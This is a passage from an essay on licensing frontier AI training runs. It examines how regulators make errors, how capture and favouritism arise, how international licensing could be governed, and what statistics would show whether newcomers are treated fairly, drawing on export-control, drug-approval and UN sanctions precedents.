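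A chemical company can test a small batch before it makes a thousand tonnes, but the comparison with AI is limited because a frontier model may behave differently from the smaller models a developer can test before training it. The authority would mainly want to know about that difference.

### A new default under the same law

A licensing authority can loosen or tighten its rule without asking the legislature. On 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS began reviewing each application on its merits. It had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve. The change took effect on publication in the Federal Register, and export control law allowed BIS to skip the usual public comment period.

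The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, if they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify several things, including that

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders,
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users, and
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

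BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS expected 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. The earlier statistics left out companies that hadn't applied because they expected to be refused. An authority known to refuse nearly everyone may therefore receive few applications and report few refusals.

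Training licences could change in the same way. Under the same statute, one administration could approve every application because it disliked licensing, and another could refuse them all because it feared AI. Officials could also change who needs a licence by moving the FLOP threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly and regulators to have the power to act fast, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A developer that has spent two years building a data centre would want some protection from a change in the final month of construction. Legislators could write the standard for approval into the law and let officials adjust only the technical details.

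### Mistakes by an honest regulator

Even an authority with no political motives will make mistakes, and when developers choose to apply will influence which ones. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models this mathematically, with drug approval as the main example.

A firm has a product of uncertain quality and knows more about it than the regulator does. At each stage it can run another test, apply for approval or give up. Both sides see the test results. Tests and applications cost the firm money. The firm would like to sell somewhat worse products than the regulator would accept.

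Suppose past experience with a strong product is equivalent to 4 successes in 10 tests, and with a weak one to 3 in 10. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 41%. After one more test, which succeeds, the estimates are

strong product: (4 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 45%

weak product: (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 36%

The regulator sees that the test succeeded but not whether the product is weak or strong. Approving it may let a weak product through, and refusing it may stop a strong one. The regulator therefore has to consider what kind of firm would apply at this point, instead of testing again.

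When testing has been short, the regulator has reason to suspect a firm that finds tests expensive, usually a small one, of applying early to avoid them. Carpenter and Ting therefore predict that wrongful refusals will fall mostly on small firms and wrongful approvals will go mostly to large ones. The pattern reverses after long testing, because a small firm that has kept paying for tests presumably believes in its product, so the regulator trusts it more, sometimes wrongly.

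They compared these predictions with about 25 years of US approvals of new drugs, using two measures of wrongful approval. The results consistently supported the prediction that, under certain conditions, wrongful approvals are less common among larger firms' approved products. The evidence is observational, so some other difference between large and small firms could be responsible.

A training licence looks more like the case of short testing, because the authority has to decide before the main model exists. If the theory carries over, established laboratories would get too many approvals and newcomers too many refusals, even from officials who favoured nobody. Public testing facilities would make tests cheaper for newcomers and reduce the wrongful refusals, but by the same logic they would increase wrongful approvals of newcomers. Making applications expensive wouldn't prevent wrongful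 approvals either, because in the model a high application cost makes the regulator trust applicants more and so approve more bad products.

Officials' own incentives can add to these errors. A drug that kills patients leads to hearings and headlines, but people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that wrongful refusals are therefore not self-correcting. It cites Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approving a new type of insulin after four months. Miller recalls that a supervisor hesitated because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

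An AI authority might become too lenient because AI developers are much better placed to complain than patients are. The drug example suggests it might instead become too cautious. It could well be lenient until its first serious accident and too cautious for years afterwards.

### The charge of capture

Many opponents of licensing expect the largest developers to end up running it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, especially to keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. An AI authority would be easy to capture because it would have to hire people with frontier experience from the few laboratories that have them. Those laboratories would also know more than the officials about which tests make sense, and could recommend the ones they already pass.

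Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. In the CSIS survey, several exporters said they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Almost all the respondents were large companies, and a newcomer lacking those connections would presumably have waited without knowing why.

Defenders of approval rules can reasonably reply that unequal approval rates don't prove capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asked whether larger firms might receive better treatment even from an agency that producers have not captured, and his later model with Ting shows one way this can happen. If an authority approves 90% of established developers and 60% of newcomers, we can't tell from those rates alone whether it is corrupt, cautious or better informed about firms it already knows.

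A licence might even help some newcomers. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examined whether approval rules affect consumers' confidence in a product before they try it. A compute provider might be more willing to rent 30,000 chips to a company it has never heard of if the authority has already examined that company.

Large companies can lobby a list-keeper too, but they gain less from it. A company that gets one competitor blacklisted still faces all the others, whereas an unnecessarily difficult licence obstructs every newcomer. Capture is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to blacklists. How much stronger depends on the licensing threshold, because few true start-ups can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, with or without a licence, but many could pay for one of 10^24.

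The authority could reduce the risk by charging the same fee whether it approves or refuses an application, and by barring senior staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave. Its conditions should also specify the results a developer must achieve, rather than require the methods big laboratories use. A newcomer with 60 employees cannot meet a condition that requires a security department of 200 people, but it might meet one that requires it to withstand a specified attack.

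### Who would hold the power internationally

A single international agency could issue every licence, or each country could license its own developers and recognise other countries' licences. Aviation uses the second approach: countries generally accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is safe to fly if the certificates meet common minimum standards, but they can withdraw that acceptance. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the United States, which had certified it.

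If countries recognised each other's licences, a developer could deal with officials who know its language and law. But developers could also favour the least careful authority, so countries would need to inspect each other's licensing. They would also need to share decisions quickly. If Japan stopped recognising a licence from Brazil, a compute provider in Chile would need to know by the next morning. A single international agency would avoid these problems, but whoever controlled it would control frontier training everywhere, which is a larger problem.

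A veto can protect a developer under a blacklist but block it under default-deny licensing. UN sanctions committees normally add names by consensus, so any of their 15 members can block a listing. China blocked the listing of Masood Azhar, the founder of a Pakistani militant group, for years before agreeing to it in 2019. If an agency with the same voting rule had to approve licences, any member could stop another country's developer from getting one.

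Suppose that each of the 15 members objects to 5% of cases, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

0.95^15 ≈ 46%

A blacklist would leave 54% of the proposed names unlisted and with access to compute, while licensing would refuse 54% of the applicants. In practice, objections would follow alliances, so developers from some countries would nearly always succeed and those from others would nearly always fail.

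The UN has partly reversed its voting rule for removals. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it. A member can still refer the case to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto, as Kadi complained to the court. A licensing agency could likewise issue a licence unless, say, two thirds of its members objected. A single hostile government could then no longer block a developer, but a dangerous run could go ahead even if a few governments were worried about it.

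Bias would also take different forms under the two systems. An agency that wanted to use a blacklist to hurt a rival country would have to name that country's companies, and a company that knows it is listed can challenge the decision. Under licensing, the agency could leave those companies' applications unanswered. Favouritism is harder to detect in a blacklist than hostility, because a company that friendly officials leave off the list has no reason to complain. Licensing is therefore more threatening than a blacklist to a country that doubts the agency's fairness, and such a country may refuse to join or may build its own chips.

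### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Figures on refusals are hard to interpret. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, as mentioned earlier, but it denied only 2%, according to MarineLink. Officials probably returned most of the other 13% without a decision. The failure rate was 2% or 15%, depending on whether that 13% counts as failures. Meeks (2026) proposed an amendment in the House of Representatives that would make BIS report approvals, denials and returned applications separately, along with average and median processing times by country. A training authority should publish the same figures and estimate how many developers decided not to apply.

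Reversals on appeal would show how often an independent reviewer disagrees with the first decision. The UN Ombudsperson's figures already provide a similar measure for one blacklist. Nothing comparable exists for export licences, because appeals stay inside the department. The share of refusals that are appealed also matters. Ten reversals out of 12 appeals would be alarming if the authority had refused 15 developers, but much less so if it had refused 500.

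To test for unfair treatment of newcomers, researchers would compare refusal rates for new and established developers with similar plans and safeguards. They should also compare the outcomes of approved runs. If newcomers' runs led to fewer serious incidents than those of established laboratories, the authority was probably demanding more of newcomers.

With so few applications, it would take years to tell whether a higher refusal rate for newcomers was more than chance. Suppose that 8 of 40 applicants in a year are newcomers, and the authority refuses 2 of them and 3 of the other 32. The refusal rates are 25% and 9%, but a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. If the same rates continued for five years, or 200 applications, that probability would fall to about 1%, but any newcomer wrongly refused in the first year might no longer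 exist by then.
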